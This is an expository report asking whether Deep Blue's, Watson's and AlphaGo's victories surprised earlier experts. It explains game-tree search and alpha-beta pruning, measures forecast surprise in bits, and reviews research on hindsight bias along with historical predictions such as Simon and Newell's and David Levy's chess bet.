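# Did Machine Victories at Chess, Go and Jeopardy Surprise the Experts of Earlier Decades?

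## What it means for a milestone to surprise an expert

Between 1997 and 2016, computers beat leading human players at chess, the American television quiz *Jeopardy!* and the board game Go. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) had been writing game programs since the 1950s, and some of them publicly predicted when, or whether, a machine would beat the best human players. Each victory was a milestone, meaning that a machine did a publicly checkable task at a stated level, such as beating a champion, for the first time. Comparing the predictions with the actual dates gives only a rough check on how well experts foresee progress in their own field, because "surprised" has several meanings and people remember their own forecasts badly.

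### The three contests

IBM built Deep Blue to beat the reigning world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Kasparov won their first match, in Philadelphia in February 1996, by 4–2 after losing the opening game. In the rematch, in New York in May 1997, Kasparov won the first game, Deep Blue won the second, the next three were draws, and Deep Blue won the sixth to take the match 3.5–2.5. The machine could evaluate 200 million positions a second, according to IBM's *Deep Blue*, a page of company history. The margin was thin, though, and according to the Computer History Museum's *Defeating the World Chess Champion*, Kasparov missed an opportunity in the second game and made a simple mistake in the last.

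In *Jeopardy!* the host reads out a clue in the form of an answer, and contestants race to buzz in with the matching question. IBM's Watson played the two most successful contestants in the show's history: Ken Jennings, who had won 74 games in a row, and Brad Rutter, who had won more than $3 million. They taped the contest in January 2011 at an IBM research centre in New York State, according to Adam Nedeff, a researcher for the National Archives of Game Show History, and it aired in February. Watson gave Toronto as a US city at one point, but it won by a wide margin, finishing the two games with $77,147 to Jennings's $24,000 and Rutter's $21,600. IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion* and PBS's *Watson Wins* (2011) both give these totals.

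Go players place black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, played Lee Sedol of South Korea, who had won 18 world titles, in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016. It won 4–1, losing only the fourth game, according to the match log in Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016). A few months earlier, the program had beaten the European champion 5–0.

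### Trees, plies and ratings

A game tree starts from one position, branches to every position that a legal move would produce, and keeps branching in the same way to the end of every possible game. Its branching factor is the average number of legal moves in a position. A ply is one move by one player, and programmers count search depth in plies. Chess has a branching factor of about 35 and a typical game lasts about 80 plies, so its tree holds about 35^80, or 10^123, lines of play. Go has a branching factor of about 250 and a typical game lasts about 150 plies, which gives roughly 10^360 lines of play.

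According to Grosse and Ba's *CSC421/2516 Lecture 22*, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, pointed out in 1949 that drawing the whole game tree would in principle solve any finite game of this kind. So nobody after 1949 had a mathematical reason to doubt that a machine could play perfect chess. The open question was how well a machine that people could build would play.

A practical program looks ahead a limited number of plies and then applies an evaluation function, a rule that scores a position without playing the game out, for example by counting each side's pieces. Looking further ahead takes much more computation. At Deep Blue's speed, checking every line six plies deep would take about nine seconds in chess and two weeks in Go. Programmers reduce the computation by pruning. An essay from the Computer History Museum describes alpha-beta pruning, in which the program drops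 a move as soon as it finds one good reply to it, and says the technique cuts the branching factor of chess from 38 to 6, or sometimes even 3.

The Elo rating, which takes its name from the physicist Arpad Elo, measures playing strength. Only differences count. A player who stands D points above an opponent has an expected score per game of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win is worth 1 and a draw one half. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76 and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. Since programs and people can share one scale, anyone could plot the best chess program's rating year by year and extend the line. Run backwards, the formula turns Kasparov's 4–2 in 1996 into a lead of about 120 points for him, and Deep Blue's 3.5–2.5 in 1997 into a lead of about 58 for the machine, though six games are far too few to fix a rating.

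### Whether, when and how

Suppose a researcher predicts in 1975 that a computer will beat the world chess champion by 1985, once programmers have taught it to plan the way grandmasters do. She is right that a computer will win, but her date is twelve years too early. She is also wrong about the method, since according to the museum essay, Deep Blue used mostly the software techniques of twenty years earlier and won mainly by being faster. Suppose also that a colleague expects fast search to be enough, but not before 2030. He is right about the method, but his earliest date is 33 years too late. Whether the 1997 match surprised either of them depends on which of their beliefs we mean.

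Real statements also need to be sorted into doubts about whether a machine would win and surprise about when it did. In 1984, thirteen years before a computer beat the world chess champion, a panel of experts at the conference of the Association for Computing Machinery could not agree whether a computer would ever defeat the top human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. Google described surprise about timing when it said AlphaGo's victory came a decade earlier than many had predicted.

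Two famous remarks fit neither case because each concerns the result of a single match. Kasparov conceded after the rematch that the computer was "far stronger than anybody expected", and Google wrote after the Seoul match that AlphaGo had won four of the five games "to everyone's surprise, including ours". Someone can doubt that a program will win this week's match and still be sure that some program will win within five years. Such remarks are therefore weak evidence of what anybody had expected decades earlier.

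Surprise about how a machine won needs similar care. At move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo made a play that, according to its makers' data, a human player had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing. The move astonished commentators, but it could also have astonished a researcher who had long expected neural networks to conquer Go. The surprise that matters for old forecasts is surprise at the method used to build the machine.

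### Measuring surprise in bits

If a forecaster left a probability behind, surprise becomes a number. The surprisal of an event is

−log2(p) bits,

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave the event beforehand. An event at one in two carries 1 bit, the same as a coin landing heads. One in eight carries 3 bits, and every further halving adds another. Move 37, at 1 in 10,000, comes to 13.3 bits as a piece of human play. A forecaster who gave an event no chance at all faces an infinite surprisal when it happens, so "never" is a very expensive forecast to get wrong.

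Few early experts stated probabilities, but some named dates. If a date means "as likely before as after", it is a median, and one further assumption converts it into a probability for any other date. Let the chance of the event be the same in every year until it happens. The probability that the event is still to come then halves every N years, where N is the median. After t years it stands at 2^(−t/N), and therefore

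P(within t years) = 1 − 2^(−t/N).

If an expert puts an event 50 years away and it happens within 20, the expert had implicitly given that a probability of 24%, since 2^(−20/50) is 0.76. The surprisal is 2.0 bits. An error of thirty years can therefore be a rather mild surprise, about as surprising as getting two heads in a row.

If an event has not happened after t years, the surprise is t/N bits. An optimist who said "ten years" and is still waiting after forty has therefore accumulated 4 bits of surprise, twice as many as the pessimist in the example.

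Assuming a constant yearly chance makes the coming year the most likely single year for the milestone to arrive. That suits an expert waiting for a breakthrough that could come at any time, but not one extending a trend. If the same expert's forecast were instead a bell curve centred on year 50 with a standard deviation of ten years, the probability of arrival within 20 years would drop from 24% to about 0.13%, and the surprisal would rise to 9.5 bits, with no change in the median. A date alone doesn't show which way an expert was reasoning, so the formula's surprisal should be treated as a lower estimate for those who reasoned from trends. The formula also assumes that the milestone will eventually arrive. An expert who meant "fifty years, if at all" should be given a probability below 24%, and one who meant "not in my lifetime" may have had no median in mind.

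### Why memory is a poor witness

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome more foreseeable once one knows it. Baruch Fischhoff reported the classic experiments in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). He gave Israeli students a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as the British campaign against the Gurkas of Nepal in 1814, along with four possible outcomes. The Before group read only the passage. Each of four After groups also read a sentence presenting a different outcome as the real one, so three of the four groups received a false ending. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the passage.

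Reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by between 3.6 and 23.4 percentage points and by 10.8 on average. Students who weren't told the outcome put the probability of a British victory at 33.8%, compared with 57.2% among students who had read that the British won. The report lowered the victory's surprisal from about 1.6 bits to 0.8. The less likely an outcome had looked beforehand, the more the report raised its estimated probability, which makes surprise harder to study.

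Fischhoff then asked new students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending. The gap barely shrank, to 9.2 points. In a third experiment, students had to guess the answers of other students who did not know the ending, and the gap was 8.7 points. A historian who tries to imagine what a programmer of 1975 would have thought about Deep Blue is doing this third task.

A further study, by Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth, comes closest to a retired expert looking back. Shortly before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, people estimated the probabilities of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had occurred. Plenty of events they had originally rated very unlikely went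 on to happen, but they remembered giving such low ratings to almost no events that happened.

The size of hindsight bias is still in some dispute. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004) pooled 95 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* and found a mean effect of 0.39 standard deviations. The replication record in FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful direct replication of Fischhoff's own work, with 890 participants and a mean effect of 0.60, and two failed ones. In one of the failures, *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, Seda and colleagues (2025) repeated the second experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled all comparisons. The other failure has almost the same design and reports its result in almost the same words, so the two may describe one sample.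 The broader literature still supports the existence of the bias, and even a modest bias is enough reason to prefer written forecasts.

Guilbault and colleagues found that attempts to reduce hindsight bias did not lower it. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*, Fischhoff (2025) concluded that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct their earlier point of view might reduce it.

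Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, distinguish three forms of the bias, all of which can affect accounts of game programs. A programmer can misremember the date he once predicted, a historian can conclude that faster chips made the 1997 chess victory inevitable, and a reader can feel sure that she would have seen it coming. Roese and Vohs add that a surprising outcome can strengthen the bias, but only once people find a coherent explanation that resolves the surprise. Each of the three victories now has a short, satisfying explanation, which is a reason to distrust anyone, expert or not, who says in retrospect that the victory was obvious.

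### Which evidence, and whose

Records of old expectations vary greatly in how firmly they establish what someone believed. A bet is the strongest evidence, followed by a dated numerical forecast, a survey, a quotation in the press and, finally, a memory.

A bet has terms, a deadline and a financial penalty for being wrong. The chess master David Levy bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won. If the stakes were even and nobody bet merely to show off, the people who bet against him thought a computer more likely than not to succeed, so his win carried at least one bit of surprise for them. But the bet was about Levy, an International Master, so it is little direct evidence of what anyone expected against a world champion. A dated numerical forecast is as precise as a bet, but the forecaster loses no money by being wrong. Survey answers tend to be quicker and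 less considered, and they depend on the wording of the question, so they are weaker evidence of what one person believed. They are better evidence than bets or forecasts of what a whole field believed, because bettors and published forecasters are volunteers with unusually strong opinions.

Press quotations are dated but often contain no checkable claim, and reporters have good reason to pick striking ones. Memory is the weakest evidence, for the reasons Fischhoff found. Google's statement that "many" had predicted a later date ranks near the bottom, because it names nobody and Google, as the winner, gains if the feat looks bigger. However, hindsight bias tends to shrink remembered surprise, so an admission of surprise after the event deserves somewhat more credit than a claim to have known all along.

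Whether a milestone surprised experts also depends on who counts as an expert, and a forecast is worth little unless we know the forecaster's field. Kasparov and Lee knew better than anyone what strong play looks like, but had no special knowledge of how fast programs were improving. Chess programmers did. A professor of AI in 1990 may well have had neither kind of knowledge because, according to the museum essay, progress in computer chess had become a matter of hardware design by the 1980s and the rest of AI had largely stopped caring about it. People who built chess machines are therefore the best source on when a machine would win at chess. The views of the wider field and its philosophical critics carry more weight on whether machines could do such things at all.

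Nobody in the 1970s is known to have been asked when a computer would win *Jeopardy!*, and David Ferrucci, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed the project only in 2006. Researchers also had no rating curve to extend for the quiz. For *Jeopardy!*, this report therefore has to use proxies, namely what researchers of the time expected of open-domain question answering (answering questions on any subject from a large body of text) and of machines that understand language in general. These proxies probably exaggerate the surprise. A researcher who believed that a machine would need a human grasp of English to win at *Jeopardy!* would have predicted the same date for both achievements, and a machine that found an easier way to win would then look more surprising than any forecast about the quiz itself might have made it.

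## The argument that sorting and graph search made the later victories foreseeable

One argument would take most of the surprise out of all three victories, the quiz included. It runs roughly as follows.

1. By the 1970s, computers sorted lists and found routes through graphs (networks of points joined by links) far faster than people, using algorithms that provably work.
2. Choosing a move in a board game is a search through a graph, in which the points are positions and the links are legal moves.
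3. A machine that searches this graph fast enough will therefore choose better moves than any person.
4. Machines keep getting faster.

On this view a win needed only speed and engineering, and anyone who knew the algorithms could have seen it coming.

Nobody seems to have published the argument in these words. The closest statements are comments in the *Superintelligence Reading Group*, a 2014 online discussion of a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. One participant wrote that computers often use "sheer brute force" to solve logical puzzles such as board games, scheduling and finding the shortest path. Another dismissed Watson as a hand-tuned expert system (a program that applies specialists' knowledge in a narrow field) whose success "was assured, given a deep wallet". A third disagreed and was surprised that Watson could handle indirect clues that would confuse many people.

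All three were writing after Watson had won, so hindsight may have biased them. The people who built chess machines are better witnesses. In *IBM's Deep Blue chess grandmaster chips*, Hsu (1999) recalled that one of his original goals for Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, was to see what would happen if he made a machine like Belle, an earlier chess computer, about a thousand times faster. He was testing premise 3 before he knew the result. Ken Thompson, who helped build Belle, later said the chess result had to happen.

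Premise 3 looks obvious today but was once controversial. Science News (1997) reported that experiments had clearly shown that faster computers play better chess, and quoted the computer scientist Monty Newborn as saying that many people had argued otherwise some years before.

### Sorting a million items

Sorting is the clearest example of premise 1. Merge sort, which John von Neumann devised in 1945, starts by treating every item as a sorted pile of one, then merges the piles in pairs. To merge two sorted piles, the program compares their first items, moves the smaller one to the output, and repeats until both piles are empty. Each round of merging takes at most n comparisons for n items and doubles the length of the piles, so sorting takes log2(n) rounds and about n log2(n) comparisons in total.

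A cruder method compares nearly every pair of items, which takes about n²/2 comparisons for n items. For a million items, merge sort takes about 20 million comparisons and the cruder method about 500 billion. A machine that makes a million comparisons a second would finish in 20 seconds with merge sort and in nearly six days with the cruder method. A person making one comparison a second without stopping would take about 230 days with merge sort and about 16,000 years with the cruder method.

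Nobody had to forecast that machines would beat people at sorting, because the method is provably correct, a short formula gives the number of steps, and the only unknown is the speed of the machine. Some later surveys include a question about when a machine will learn to sort from examples, which is a different problem. The argument is appealing because people hope that games work the same way sorting does.

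### Finding the shortest route

Edsger Dijkstra published his shortest-path algorithm in 1959. Suppose we want the shortest route from A to D in a group of four towns with these roads: A to B is 4 miles, A to C is 1, C to B is 2, B to D is 5 and C to D is 8. The algorithm keeps a table of the shortest distance found so far to each town. It repeatedly picks the nearest town whose distance isn't yet final and marks that distance as final.

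From A, the table shows B at 4 and C at 1. C is nearest, so the program settles it and checks the roads from it. Going through C brings B down to 3 and puts D at 9. B is now the nearest place not yet settled, and going through B brings D down to 8. The program settles D and stops, having found the route A, C, B, D. This method always finds the shortest route as long as no road has a negative length.

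In 1968 Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael added a sense of direction, in an algorithm called A* (pronounced "A star"). For each point n it computes

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the distance travelled so far and h(n) is an estimate of the distance still to go, such as the straight line on a map. The program explores the point with the lowest f first, so it wastes less time on roads that lead away from the goal. If h never overestimates the remaining distance, the first route that A* completes is still the shortest.

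An estimate that is too low, even one that always returns zero, slows A* down but never makes it produce a wrong route. A chess program also relies on an estimate, but a poor one can lead it to choose a bad move.

### Adding an opponent

Unlike a route-finder, a chess player has an opponent who chooses every second move and tries to do as much damage as possible. Minimax deals with this by working backwards from the positions at the bottom of the search tree. The program scores those positions, then gives each earlier position the highest score among its successors if it is the program's turn to move, or the lowest if it is the opponent's. It then plays the move with the best score. This procedure is a graph traversal, like route-finding, so premise 2 holds for board games.

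Alpha-beta pruning gets the same answer as a full search while scoring fewer positions. *Best-Case Analysis of Alpha-Beta Pruning* illustrates this with a small tree that has three moves at each turn and is searched three plies deep, giving 27 positions at the bottom. The table below shows the scores the program has to look at, with a question mark for each position it never scores.

| Program's move | After reply 1 | After reply 2 | After reply 3 | Value of the move |
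|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4, 1, −2 | 6, ?, ? | 7, ?, ? | 4 |
| Second | 3, 0, 0 | ?, ?, ? | ?, ?, ? | at most 3 |
| Third | 1, −1, −4 | ?, ?, ? | ?, ?, ? | at most 1 |

After the first move and the first reply, the program can get at most 4. After the second reply, the first position it examines is worth 6, so this reply would give the program at least 6. The opponent will never choose it, because the first reply holds the program to 4, so the program can skip the other two positions. The opponent rejects the third reply for the same reason, which makes the first move worth 4. The opponent can answer the second move with a reply that holds the program to 3. The program already has a move worth 4, so it can drop the second move without examining any other replies. It can drop the third move for the same reason.

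The program has scored 11 positions instead of 27. James Slagle and John Dixon showed in 1969 that the minimum for a tree with b moves per position and depth d is

b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1,

where the brackets round d/2 up and down. Here that is 9 + 3 − 1 = 11. For an even depth the minimum is about twice the square root of the full number of positions, so in the best case a program can look almost twice as far ahead for the same effort. It also explains the Computer History Museum's figures for chess, where pruning reduces the branching factor from 38 to 6, since the square root of 38 is 6.2.

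The best case requires the program to try the best move first in every position, but it can't know which move is best before searching. In practice, it can score the positions one move ahead with its evaluation function and sort them, so chess programs use sorting too. According to the same notes, real performance comes reasonably close to the best case. The saving is much smaller when moves are tried in random order. Samuel Fuller, John Gaschnig and James Gillogly estimated in 1973 that the effective branching factor then grows as about b^0.72, which is 13 for chess, compared with 6 in the best case.

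*Alpha Beta*, a page on ChessProgramming.org, quotes John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, as saying that human chess players prune roughly as alpha-beta does, but that neither Alan Turing nor Claude Shannon noticed this. An expert in 1950 therefore lacked a step that the argument needs, but all the steps were available by 1975, when Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore published their analysis of alpha-beta.

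### How far does speed get you?

Dijkstra's algorithm settles each point at most once, which is practical for a road map. But Shannon estimated that chess has about 10^43 positions. Each of the 361 points on a Go board can be empty, black or white, which gives 3^361 or about 10^172 arrangements, though only about one in a hundred is legal. No machine will visit every position in either game. Pruning only halves the exponent in the number of lines of play, so searching to the end of the game is still infeasible. In chess, it reduces 10^123 lines to about 10^62, which would take around 10^46 years at Deep Blue's speed.

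The table gives the time a machine with Deep Blue's speed would need to look only a fixed number of plies ahead, first if it scored every position at that depth and then if it pruned perfectly. The calculation uses 35 moves per position for chess and 250 for Go.

| Plies ahead | Chess, all lines | Chess, best pruning | Go, all lines | Go, best pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 seconds | under a thousandth of a second | 14 days | 0.2 seconds |
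| 8 | 3 hours | 0.02 seconds | 2,400 years | 39 seconds |
| 10 | 160 days | half a second | 150 million years | 2.7 hours |
| 12 | 535 years | 18 seconds | 9 trillion years | 28 days |

With three minutes to think, this idealised machine searches 12 plies ahead in chess and 8 in Go. The shallower search is a real handicap, but a chess program that searched 8 plies would still be very strong. If the branching factor were the only difficulty, a Deep Blue for Go should have been at least a respectable player. Yet *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (The New York Times, 1997) called the Deep Blue approach "powerless against the intricacies of Go", and this was true of the programs of the day.

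Another example is Arimaa, a board game designed to be easy for people and hard for computers, with a branching factor far larger than Go's. A participant in the 2014 reading group brought it up and wrote that computers were "nowhere close" to beating the top players. A later reply in the same thread links to an April 2015 news report that a computer had done it. People rely heavily on branching factors, perhaps because they are easy to quote, but they are poor predictors of when computers will beat the best players at a game.

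### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

The standard objection in the 1970s was that this growth would be too much for any machine. Sir James Lighthill made the best-known statement of it. According to McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, Lighthill was a famous hydrodynamicist who had been asked to assess the field by the head of Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and responses from other scientists, including Donald Michie, a leading British AI researcher.

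According to the encyclopedia article *Lighthill report*, Lighthill found that chess programs were no better than human amateurs. General algorithms ran into a combinatorial explosion, in which the number of cases multiplies with every step. Their running times quickly became impractical unless programmers supplied detailed heuristics (rules of thumb) for the particular problem. Lighthill divided the field into three categories and expected researchers to abandon the middle one, which covered robots and game programs, within 25 years. Deep Blue won in 1997, a year before that period would have ended.

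There are two good replies to Lighthill, at least about chess. First, his point about heuristics is true, but it is a problem only for someone who wants a general problem-solver. A team that wants to beat Kasparov can spend years on heuristics that work only for chess.

The second reply is that the work grows exponentially with search depth, but computer speed was growing exponentially with time, and the two largely cancel. With good pruning, searching one more ply in chess multiplies the work by about 6, which is 2.6 doublings. If speed doubles every two years, a program gains a ply roughly every five years without anyone having a new idea. In Go, one more ply multiplies the work by about 16, or four doublings, so it takes eight years. Hsu's thousandfold speed-up adds nearly four plies in chess. Progress is therefore slow but steady, which is enough to win eventually if deeper search keeps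 producing better play. Lighthill was right that chess programs were weak in 1973, but the combinatorial explosion was not a reason to think they would stay weak.

### Dreyfus and the way people play

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected on different grounds. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) and the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that a strong chess player sees the position as a whole, is drawn to the part of the board that matters, and only then calculates a few lines. A program, in his view, has no such sense of what is relevant, so it must count through the alternatives and runs into the combinatorial explosion. He wrote in 1965 that no program could play even amateur chess. Two years later Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, beat Dreyfus.

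Losing a game doesn't prove him wrong, and his description of human players may well be accurate. But it doesn't support his conclusion about machines, because a program can find the grandmaster's move by a route that no grandmaster would take, and for chess that was enough. Many AI researchers shared his underlying attitude, if not his pessimism. Reliable Plant's *Brute-force analysis needed to master complex game* says the field long derided brute force as a cop-out because it matched the results of human thought without matching the way people think.

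*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) nevertheless calls Dreyfus's critique "very prescient" and says it could have improved AI research if it had been less hostile to researchers. That judgment is about his account of AI as a whole, where he did much better than the insiders of his day. Chess is about the worst example for his critique, and Go supports it better. According to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player*, AlphaGo used one neural network to narrow down the moves worth considering and another to estimate the chance of winning from a position. The first network does something like what Dreyfus said programs couldn't do, so he was right that this ability mattered but wrong that machines couldn't have it.

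### The missing evaluation function

Armstrong and his co-authors recommend looking for the unstated assumption in a prediction, since the real disagreement is usually there. Between premises 2 and 3, this argument assumes that somebody can write a good evaluation function. A program that stops searching before the end of the game depends on one, so premise 3 holds only if that assumption is true, and neither sorting nor route-finding gives any reason to believe it.

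Suppose that, in the same small tree, the evaluation function has overrated the position it scored 4, which is really worth 0. The program's first move is then worth only 1. The second move may well be better, but the program discarded most of the positions that would have settled the question. It may therefore have chosen the wrong move even though it made no mistakes in the search. A* can recover from a poor estimate because it continues until it reaches the goal, where it has the true distance, but a chess program stops long before the game ends.

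In chess, searching deeper can make up for a crude evaluation. Counting the pieces is a crude measure, but a player who is a rook ahead usually wins, and many blunders lose a piece within a few plies, soon enough for a search to detect. Go has no comparable measure, because the stones are all alike and whether a group of them is strong or already doomed may depend on fights dozens of moves away. I. J. Good, a British mathematician, recognised this difficulty in 1965, in a passage that *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* quotes. He wrote that programming a computer to play Go well would require either formalising the principles of strategy or designing a program that learns, and that the principles are "more qualitative and mysterious than in chess".

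This explains the puzzle in the table above. Searching eight plies ahead in Go is of little use if the program can't tell who is ahead at the end of them. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto recall in *Go-bot, go* (2014) that after Deep Blue won, many people assumed computer scientists would eventually build programs that could win at any game. But Go programs still couldn't beat the best human players. Hsu thought brute force would be enough, and a decade after the chess match he proposed a Go machine similar to Deep Blue. He comes closest to being a named believer in the full argument. When a machine did win, it combined Monte Carlo tree search with an evaluation function that it had learned, because nobody had managed to write a good one by hand.

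### A quiz clue has no graph

For *Jeopardy!*, the argument fails earlier, at premise 2. McKinsey's *The programmer's dilemma* describes a clue that IBM's engineers used in the early days of Watson, which asked for the northernmost of the four countries that had no diplomatic relations with the United States. A person can see at once that the task is to list the countries and then compare their latitudes. But the clue doesn't supply the positions, legal moves or test for reaching the goal that a graph search needs. The program first had to parse the sentence into nouns, verbs and phrases to work out what it was looking for.

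Answering the clue is a search through documents or candidate answers only in a sense that covers almost anything. The hard work is then constructing the graph and recognising the goal, and Dijkstra's algorithm takes both as given. A researcher in 1975 could not have estimated how long it would take to answer the clue, because there were no values of b and d to put into the formula.

The participant who claimed that a large budget assured Watson's success didn't say how early money would have been enough, which further weakens the claim. In 2011 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked whether anyone could have built something like Watson in 2000 and, if not, which advances of the following decade had made the difference. If money had been enough, the answer to his first question would be yes.

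The argument also proves too much. Finding a proof can be described as a search through a graph of valid steps, and writing a program as a search through possible programs. By the same four premises, machines should have overtaken mathematicians and programmers at about the same time as chess players. In 2014, the participant who listed the successes of brute force conceded this and named theorem proving and programming as counterexamples. Machines have since become much better at programming. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. But this progress came from large neural networks trained on human text and code, which nobody could have derived from sorting algorithms like merge sort.

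### Tasks that people do without thinking

Donald Knuth, who co-wrote the alpha-beta analysis, said that AI had succeeded at essentially everything that requires "thinking" but had failed at most of what people and animals do "without thinking". Bostrom quotes this remark, and the reading group discussed it. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made a similar point in *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that it is fairly easy to get a computer to perform at an adult level at checkers or on intelligence tests, but very hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. He attributed this to evolution, which had hundreds of millions of years to perfect seeing and moving but only a very short time to work on abstract reasoning.

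The contrast was already visible in the 1970s. The website Afflictor excerpts an essay from late in that decade that appears to be by Moravec. According to the essay, chess programs by then regularly played at good amateur level, while human performance in most areas seemed "as elusive as ever" despite thousands of person-years of work.

This suggests that sorting and route-finding resemble tasks whose rules people can write down completely, such as making legal moves in chess. People judge Go positions and understand sentences well without being able to say how. It is easy to overlook how much of a skill works this way. The pioneers, for example, used the pruning behind alpha-beta in their own games without noticing it.

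Knuth's rule has exceptions. One participant in the reading group partly disagreed with it because "thinking" tasks also involve working out which computation to do, and automating that still seemed out of reach. Another replied that mathematics and programming need no eyes or hands and were still largely beyond machines, so "thinking" did not seem close to solved either. Chess also brought fewer gains in other areas than many had hoped. A commenter in the follow-up discussion, *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, granted that it taught programmers to traverse large search spaces efficiently, but saw little in it that carried over to general AI.

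### How, whether and when

The argument is right about how a machine would win at chess, where fast search with a crude evaluation won. It is about half right about Go and entirely wrong about *Jeopardy!*. An expert who relied on it in 1975 should have been unsurprised by Deep Blue's method but quite surprised by the methods that won at Go and *Jeopardy!*.

The argument is strong for chess, but it also assumes that computers would keep getting faster and that deeper search would keep improving play. The experts who could not agree in 1984 whether a computer would ever beat the best human player had every algorithm in this section available to them, so the doubters presumably rejected one of those assumptions. The argument is weaker for Go, because it also requires a usable evaluation function, but it was still rash to say that a machine would never win at a finite game with simple rules.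 The argument gives almost no reason to expect a win at Jeopardy. Anyone who expected one in the 1970s needed other grounds, such as a general belief that machines will eventually do whatever brains do.

The argument is nearly useless for predicting when the victories would come. When AlphaGo's first professional victory became public, Francesca Rossi, then at IBM, said that AI researchers "were waiting for computers to master Go" but did not expect it so soon (Conn, 2016, *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?*).

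Even for chess, knowing the algorithms alone would have left the date of a machine victory uncertain by decades. Nobody in 1975 could calculate how many plies a program would need to search to beat a world champion. If two experts accepted premises 1 to 4, but one guessed eight plies and the other fourteen, their predicted dates would be thirty years apart at five years a ply. To narrow that range, they would have had to measure how much stronger each extra ply made a program, and then watch how quickly programs came to search deeper.

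## Chess: forecasts from 1957 to 1997 and the trend behind them

In 1982, Ken Thompson published measurements of how much an extra ply of search added to Belle's strength. Earlier forecasters had little to extrapolate from, so they guessed or argued from methods they believed in, and were wrong by a decade or more. Later forecasters could extrapolate from a trend, and several came within three years of the right date. Others, including Thompson, distrusted the trend and missed by more than a decade.

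### Simon and Newell's ten years

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, made the first famous forecast at a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America in 1957 and published it the next year. They predicted that a digital computer would win the world chess title within ten years, provided that the rules let it compete. *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* reproduces the passage. They also predicted that, within the same ten years, computers would produce an important new mathematical theorem and music that critics would admire, and that psychological theories would take the form of computer programs.

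Deep Blue won thirty years after the 1967 deadline, which no machine came close to meeting. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) say in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* that programmers couldn't get a machine to follow the rules of chess until 1958. Eight years later, Mac Hack reached the standard of an average tournament player, a rating of about 1500. Bobby Fischer's rating peaked at 2785, according to Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*. A player rated nearly 1,300 points below an opponent can expect to score about one point in every 1,700 games.

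Simon and Newell therefore had no record of chess results to extrapolate. They cited recent developments and the speed of research, and the title of their article, "Heuristic Problem Solving", suggests that they expected programs guided by rules of thumb to succeed. If ten years was their median, they had accumulated 4 bits of surprise by 1997. But people rarely announce a prediction they consider only 50% likely. If they were 90% sure and the yearly chance of success was constant, the chance of no success would be one in ten over one decade and one in 10,000 over four, which is 13.3 bits, as unlikely as AlphaGo's move 37.

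Simon didn't see his prediction as a failure. In 1998 the computer scientist William Rapaport wrote to ask him where it had appeared. Simon gave the reference in his reply (Rapaport and Simon 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*) and added that he regarded the four predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He wrote that he would make them again for the same reasons. *A Prediction Ahead of its Time* reports that he put his chess error at a factor of four, forty years instead of ten. Presumably he was giving himself credit for predicting that a machine would become champion at all. He deserves that credit, because no machine could play a decent game when he made the prediction, but his date was useless for planning.

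The clause about the rules is odd. *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), a discussion on Usenet, an early system of internet forums, includes a reminder that the World Chess Federation didn't let computers hold its titles, so the forecast, read literally, could hardly fail. Simon does not use this defence in his letter.

### Levy's bet

In August 1968 David Levy, then the Scottish chess champion, beat John McCarthy in a friendly game at a party in Edinburgh. McCarthy told him that a program would beat him within ten years. Levy, who earned £895 a year, offered to bet £500 that it wouldn't. McCarthy and Donald Michie, who was sitting nearby, each took half the bet. Levy and Newborn (1982) tell this story in *The Levy Bet*, and Levy told it again in 2005 for the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006).

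Other accounts name different people. Regan writes that Levy bet against Newell. *Chess and Informatics*, a set of lecture slides, lists McCarthy and Newell as his opponents and $1,000 as the stake. Both are probably mistaken. Levy was there, and his two accounts agree though they are 23 years apart. The £500 was also worth $1,250 at the time, not $1,000. The $1,000 may come from a bet Levy later made with somebody else.

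Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also bet against Levy. He was so sure of winning that he offered to shorten the term to five years, but Levy thought that unfair to Papert and gave him the full ten, for £250. Ed Kozdrowicki, who had co-written a chess program, bet another £250. Around 1974 Michie doubled his stake, which brought the total to £1,250, and made a side bet that the winning program would be one he had helped to develop. Nobody wrote the terms down, and Kozdrowicki never paid.

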